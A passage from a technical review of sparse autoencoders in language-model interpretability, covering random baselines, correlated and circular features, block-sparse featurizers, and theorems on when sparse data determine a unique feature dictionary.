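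The baselines also involve more learning than their names suggest. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point can be 0.8 times that starting point plus 0.6 times any perpendicular direction, so it can have a cosine of about 0.6 with almost any feature. A random direction in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically has a cosine of about 0.02. A stricter limit of 0.95 still allows a cosine of about 0.31. Under that limit, the editing score fell only to 0.68 and the one-column probe score only to 0.64.

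The encoder can still learn when each column should activate even if the directions are random and fixed. Because the probes use only those activations, the random encoder is the stricter control for probing. Its score of 0.64 shows how much a researcher can gain just by choosing the best of tens of thousands of random readouts.

Korznikov and colleagues also trained SAEs on synthetic activations with 3,200 random feature directions in 100 dimensions and about 20 features active at once. When some features were much rarer than others, all four types of SAE explained about 71% of the variance. The TopK SAE recovered 43% of the true features, and the other three recovered 7–9%, mainly the most common ones. When all features were equally common, the TopK SAE recovered 99.9%, while the other three found almost none.

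This test may be harder than reading a real layer. The earlier sparse-recovery formula gives a requirement of about 230 dimensions, but fewer are enough here because feature values are never negative. The TopK result shows that the directions could still be learned when all features were equally common.

### A control, not a portrait of the network

These results support using random codes as controls if the control matches the claim. A random dictionary of the same shape is enough to test a claim about geometry. For a claim about SAE scores, the control should be another SAE, trained on a random model or with some of its parts random, because the trained parts can still adapt to the data. In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023), learned features consistently had higher interpretability scores than simpler baselines, but the trained baselines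 used by Korznikov and colleagues are harder to beat.

Random-code theory predicts the average overlap in published SAE dictionaries fairly well, but it is less reliable as a description of a network because it assumes that all features are about equally easy to read. Capacity formulas based on random directions could therefore be roughly right for a typical feature and badly wrong for one with low leverage.

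Even an accurate description of an SAE's dictionary would not describe the network's own. Average leverage is d/n, and the researcher chooses n, the number of columns. For the same layer of Pythia-160M, average leverage is 0.19 in an SAE with 4,084 columns and 0.012 in one with 65,536, although the network's features are the same in both cases. The ratio to the floor is more stable, but it does not measure the network either. In Korznikov and colleagues' synthetic test, the true dictionary was random and therefore close to the floor, but most of the SAEs learned directions that differed from the true ones. Measuring leverage in those SAEs would show whether an SAE's ratio gives any information about the dictionary that generated the data.

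## Correlated, curved and unidentified features

Features in real text are correlated, and some lie on curves instead of single directions. Most of the capacity and recovery results in earlier sections ignore these correlations and give each feature one direction, and many also treat the dictionary as known. Correlation and curvature make it harder to tell whether an SAE has found the network's own features, or whether there is only one correct list to find.

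### When overlap helps

Some of the borrowed theorems assume independence. For example, Ivanitskiy and colleagues prove that with a suitable dictionary, a ReLU readout very probably identifies exactly the active features when up to about d/log n are active on average. Their proof assumes that each feature switches on independently of the others.

Correlation can change which code is best. Suppose the two features in the earlier one-dimensional layer are the words "December" and "Christmas", each present in 10% of texts. They appear together in 1% of texts if they are independent, and in 8.2% if their correlation is 0.8. The table shows how much of each feature's variance two codes leave unexplained.

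| Code and decoder | Independent | Correlated |
|---|---|---|
| Opposite directions, h = x₁ − x₂, read by a ReLU | 11% | 91% |
| Same direction, h = x₁ + x₂, read as h/2 | 50% | 10% |

The opposed code fails on correlated features because they cancel each other whenever both are present. Even the best possible decoder would leave 83% of the variance unexplained.

With a shared direction, the readout for "December" is x₁/2 + x₂/2. The second term is interference, but when both words are present it supplies the missing half of the signal. The readout is wrong only when one word appears alone, in which case it gives one half for both words. In general, the readout leaves (1 − ρ)/2 of the variance unexplained, where ρ is the correlation between x₁ and x₂.

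Elhage and colleagues saw a similar pattern in their toy models. Training made correlated features perpendicular if there was room, placed them close together if there wasn't, and merged them into one direction when space was tightest.

### Clusters and cycles in real text

Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, studied this effect using the correlations in real text. For each passage in a text corpus, they listed which of 10,000 common words it contained, so the features are known. They then trained the ReLU network of Elhage and colleagues to compress and reconstruct these lists.

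With 200 dimensions, words with related meanings formed clusters. The clusters weakened at 800 dimensions but returned when training penalised large weights. The penalty favours the clusters because filtering interference with a ReLU requires every feature direction to have a length of about 1, so the squared lengths of n features add up to about n. A network that keeps only the d strongest patterns of co-occurrence needs a total of d. In the two-word example, the totals are 2 for the opposed code and 1 for the shared one.

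The twelve months formed a circle in calendar order, because January occurs more often with December and February than with August. The overlaps were useful because "December" raised the readout for "Christmas", and the contributions of all twelve months together nearly cancelled. A linear readout explained 98% of the months' variance, although no two of their directions were perpendicular.

Reconstruction of the word "Beatles" depended even more on context. The network explained over half of the word's variance in real passages, but almost none when "Beatles" was the only word in the input. In 81% of the passages containing "Beatles", the other words improved the reconstruction. When similar words appeared without "Beatles", the ReLU and a negative constant suppressed the false reading.

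A decoder that treats all overlap as noise would discard most of the evidence for "Beatles". A test that activates one feature at a time would wrongly suggest that the network doesn't store the word. But relying on context makes mistakes more likely when familiar features appear in unfamiliar combinations, since the overlaps reflect correlations in the training data.

Capacity formulas that assume random directions can give estimates that are too high or too low when features are correlated. If a feature has an overlap of 0.1 with each of 20 related features, and all 20 are active, their contributions add up to 2 instead of mostly cancelling. The feature's own signal is only 1. The added contributions help detect the feature if it is usually present when the others are active, but otherwise they cause a false positive.

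It is unclear how many words benefit from context in this way. At 800 dimensions, a linear readout explained at least half the variance of the 522 most frequent words, while another 4,073 reached that level only with the ReLU. Some of the frequent words may simply have each been represented by a nearly dedicated dimension.

### Features on circles and curves

Prieto and colleagues treat the months as twelve features arranged in a circle. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, instead treat "month" as one feature with two dimensions. They call a multi-dimensional feature irreducible if no rotation or shift splits it into parts that are either statistically independent or never active together. Latitude and longitude might be independent, for example, and breeds of dog might never be active together. A circle is irreducible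 because a point's horizontal position leaves only two possible vertical positions, and both coordinates are usually nonzero.

Engels and colleagues looked for such features by grouping SAE columns that pointed in similar directions and rebuilding the activations from one group at a time. In GPT-2, the groups for days of the week, months, and years of the 20th century formed circles in the right order. They ranked 9th, 28th and 15th among 1,000 groups on a measure of irreducibility.

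The circles also affect what some models do. Mistral 7B correctly completed 31 of 49 prompts such as "Two days from Monday is", and 125 of 144 similar prompts about months. Engels and colleagues replaced the model's position on the circle with that of another day, and set the rest of the activation to its average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation. Positions between the days also had meaning, with "very late on Monday" closer to Tuesday and "very early on Monday" closer to Sunday. However, the search found few other interpretable examples, and Engels and colleagues could not tell whether such features are rare or their method missed them.

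In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) found a more complicated curve in Claude 3.5 Haiku. To continue text with a fixed line width, the model has to track how many characters are in the current line. The average activation vectors for counts from 1 to 150 follow a twisting curve, and six dimensions capture 95% of its variance. Changing the activation only within those six dimensions changed whether the model started a new line.

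A curve is a compromise between a straight line, which would need a very large range of values to hold 150 distinguishable positions, and a separate direction for each count, which would take 150 dimensions. Some attention heads also make use of the curve by rotating it so that each count lines up with a slightly larger line width, which produces a strong match just before the line is full.

Fitting the curve into six dimensions creates interference. As two counts move apart, the similarity of their vectors falls below zero and then rises above it again. Similarity between nearby counts is useful, though, unlike similarity between the codewords of an error-correcting code, because it means a small disturbance changes the count by only a few characters.

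A circle can come from correlations or from the network's computation. Prieto and colleagues also examined a network trained on modular addition, where the circle comes from the computation because the numbers have no correlations that could produce one. Keeping only the sine and cosine coordinates of the number embeddings gave 94% accuracy, while removing them gave 3%.

### What a sparse decoder returns on a circle

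Suppose activation vectors lie on a circle of radius 1, and an SAE has m evenly spaced columns in the same plane. If two columns may be active at once, three columns can reproduce every point exactly. If only one may be active, the SAE has to approximate each point by a multiple of the nearest column. The average share of the squared length that it loses is

½[1 − sin(2π/m)/(2π/m)].

| Columns | Share lost with one active column |
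|---|---|
| 4 | 18% |
| 7 | 6.4% |
| 12 | 2.3% |
| 24 | 0.6% |

Doubling the number of columns cuts the loss to about a quarter, so a large SAE can keep dividing the circle into smaller pieces. Sparsity favours this solution over the exact one with three columns. The columns then look like separate features, each for a small part of the circle. They are not unique, because rotating them all by the same angle gives the same average loss.

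In Claude 3.5 Haiku, ten columns covered the 150 character counts, with two or three active at a time. One responded to counts of roughly 35 to 55. The columns together reconstructed the curve well, but Gurnee and colleagues call the need to follow so many pieces and their interactions a "complexity tax".

*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) tested five types of SAE on Llama-3.1-8B. Adding columns kept improving the reconstruction of a curve well after the columns outnumbered the dimensions the curve occupied, whereas ideally a small fixed group of columns would span each curve. When the concept was the calendar year, some columns responded to the last digit, and so became active every ten years, while others responded to the decade.

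Reassembling the pieces is also difficult. Bhalla and colleagues took the three columns most relevant to each of colours, days and temperature. They could tell which columns belonged together from how often the columns were active together, but not from how similar their directions were. Engels and colleagues had grouped columns by direction, which may be one reason they found so few circles.

### Choosing blocks instead of single directions

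Compressed sensing already has a method, called block or group sparsity, for features with several dimensions. *Structuring Sparsity* (Fel, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) uses it in block-sparse featurizers, which divide the dictionary into small blocks of directions. For each input, the featurizer computes the values in every block, keeps the k blocks whose vectors of values are longest and sets the rest to zero. The values within a chosen block can vary freely, so one block can represent a whole circle.

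Blocks also shorten the list of active features. Specifying which 4 of 256 three-dimensional blocks are active takes 27 bits, while specifying 12 of 768 separate columns takes 86. Fel and colleagues needed fewer bits to describe the vision model DINOv3's activations with blocks than with single directions, counting the bits for the values and the remaining error. The blocks used two to four dimensions on average, even when 16 were available.

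*A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers* (Jerpelea and Ananthram, 2026) tested the method on 128 synthetic features, half straight and half curved, with four active at a time. The table shows how much of a feature's variance each method recovered when features were independent and when some tended to occur together.

| Method | Independent | Correlated |
|---|---|---|
| SAE, best single column | 0.36 | 0.36 |
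| SAE, columns grouped after training | 0.65 | 0.59 |
| Block-sparse featurizer | 0.77 | 0.77 |

The grouped SAE is the fairer comparison, because a single column can explain at most half the variance of a circle. Blocks still do better than the grouped SAE, and correlations don't reduce their score. But the data suit the method, since every feature fits inside one three-dimensional block.

Even so, training often split a feature between two blocks, which captured nearly perpendicular parts of it. Reducing the number of blocks to the number of features didn't help. Jerpelea and Ananthram then changed the selection rule so that two strongly overlapping blocks could not both be active. On the correlated data, this raised the share of well-recovered curved features from 77% to 90%. Blocks larger than the feature caused the opposite problem, with one block sometimes absorbing up to three straight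 features. Attempts to train blocks of mixed sizes failed.

The evidence on real networks comes from vision models. Jerpelea and Ananthram found that most features in DINOv3 and CLIP were still spread over several blocks. *Guided Group Featurizers (GGF)* (2026) adds guidance from the objects in an image, and its groups responded more coherently across images than those of three other methods.

### When sparse data determine the dictionary

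Without sparsity, activations cannot determine a dictionary. For any invertible matrix R, the activation vector h = Wx also equals (WR)(R⁻¹x), so the dictionary WR explains the data equally well. Sparsity usually rules out WR because R⁻¹x has many more nonzero entries than x.

Suppose exactly two features are active on each input, and any four feature directions are linearly independent. The activations for French texts that mention a musician lie in one plane, and those for French texts that contain computer code lie in another. The planes meet only along the French direction, so we can identify that direction from the data. If French occurred only with musicians, there would be no second plane containing the French direction, and we could not identify it this way.

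Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, prove a general version. They assume that every activation vector is a sum of at most k of n features with non-negative strengths, and that the dictionary satisfies the lower half of the restricted isometry property of order 2k. Every set of k features must also occur, with sufficiently varied strengths. Another dictionary that meets the same isometry condition and reproduces every activation vector must then be identical, apart from the order of its columns, if any of the following holds:

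- it has n columns and uses at most k at once;
- it always uses fewer than k;
- it has fewer than n columns and always uses fewer than 2k.

A smaller dictionary must therefore use at least twice as many columns on some inputs. Peng and colleagues call the features of the unique dictionary atomic. Earlier uniqueness results compared only dictionaries with the same n and k.

No text corpus could meet the condition on combinations, because with a million features and 100 active at a time, most of the possible sets will never occur. The theorem also does not cover the case where a dictionary has more than n columns and uses at least k of them. This matters in practice because nobody knows n for a real layer. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) proves a uniqueness result for unknown n, in which the data determine the smallest set of features that explains them.

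A second theorem by Peng and colleagues is closer to practice because it covers dictionaries that are too small and only approximately fit the data. Such a dictionary still recovers the most common features, provided its loss is within a constant factor of the best possible and no feature almost always accompanies another. But the guarantee is weak. If a feature's frequency is inversely proportional to the square of its rank, a dictionary with 131,072 columns is guaranteed to recover only about 360 features, with the unknown constant set to 1. In simulations, SAEs recovered a much larger share.

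### Splitting and absorption

The condition on combinations fails when one feature implies another. Suppose a network has perpendicular directions for "pet" and "dog" features, and both are active at 1 whenever a text mentions a dog. An SAE with the true dictionary needs two active columns for such a text, while an SAE with a merged "pet and dog" column can reconstruct it just as accurately with one.

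If a sparse autoencoder (SAE) uses a merged column for "pet and dog" to represent texts about dogs, its "pet" column stays inactive on those texts, even though they are about pets. Researchers call this absorption. If the SAE also has a merged column for "pet and cat", the general "pet" column may disappear. This is feature splitting, in which several specific columns in a larger SAE replace a general column in a smaller one.

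Peng and colleagues predict that the general feature should return if the SAE is large enough and is allowed to use enough columns at once. They tested this on columns for text beginning with "a". The table shows how often the column closest to this general feature was active on text with four more specific beginnings.

| SAE columns | "ab" | "ah" | "ap" | "as" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 96% | 100% | 88% | 99% |
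| 2,048 | 24% | 100% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 95% | 100% | 93% | 98% |

In the middle SAE, separate columns had taken over most of "ab", "ap" and "as". The largest SAE recovered both the general feature and the specific ones, but it could also use four times as many columns at once as the smaller two. The dip disappeared when Peng and colleagues let the smaller SAEs use the same number, so splitting may come mostly from too strict a limit on active columns. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) likewise reports that setting the wrong number of active columns leads an SAE to learn wrong features.

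Even then, the directions may not be unique. If "dog" is active only when "pet" is, part of the "pet" direction can move between the two columns without changing which texts activate each column. For such hierarchies, Peng and colleagues guarantee only that an SAE finds when each feature is active.

### Testing whether SAEs find the same features

If atomic features exist, different SAEs should recover many of the same ones. Peng and colleagues tested this on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into a single vector. About 70% of the directions in SAEs with 4,096 columns had a match in every larger SAE. SAEs trained on different datasets shared 26–59% of their directions, whereas the directions of greatest variance rarely matched from one dataset to another.

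This is far more agreement than chance would produce, but a match required a cosine of only 0.7. An equal blend of two perpendicular features has a cosine of 0.71 with each, so a merged column could count as a match for a pure one. SAEs could also agree because they share a bias. The tests with known categories, such as the first letters of a text, are therefore more convincing evidence that SAEs find real features. Peng and colleagues have not yet repeated these tests on the internal layers of a language model.

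They also argue that curves are compatible with atomic features, because ordinary features that are active in overlapping ranges can trace out a curve. Small sets of SAE columns recovered curves for dates and colours. Larger SAEs could help decide between the two accounts. Extra columns should keep dividing a true circle into smaller pieces, whereas atomic features should stop changing once an SAE has found them. Peng and colleagues found that larger SAEs kept a similar number of broad features overall, but they don't report this separately for features on curves.

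Results on synthetic data are less encouraging. Plascencia (2026), in *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, trained 200 SAEs on data in which some features implied others. None recovered the full dictionary or merged the features as the best sparse solution would. Their reconstructions were nearly perfect, but the typical cosine between a true feature and the closest learned column was only 0.5 to 0.7. This agrees with the earlier recovery tests, in which SAEs often learned wrong directions.

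The two sets of results are compatible because the recovery theorem covers only dictionaries that reach a low loss with the right number of active columns, and Plascencia's SAEs used about ten times as many active columns as there were active features. Ordinary SAE training has few guarantees of its own. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) proves that the true dictionary is the unique best solution of SAE training, but only as features become so rare that almost no input has more than one. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) adds that the usual encoder is probably too simple to find the solutions that uniqueness theorems describe.

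Setting the number of active columns correctly might therefore remove some of these failures. In Peng and colleagues' simulations, moderate errors in this number did little harm. In a language model, however, nobody knows the correct number, and it probably varies from one input to the next.
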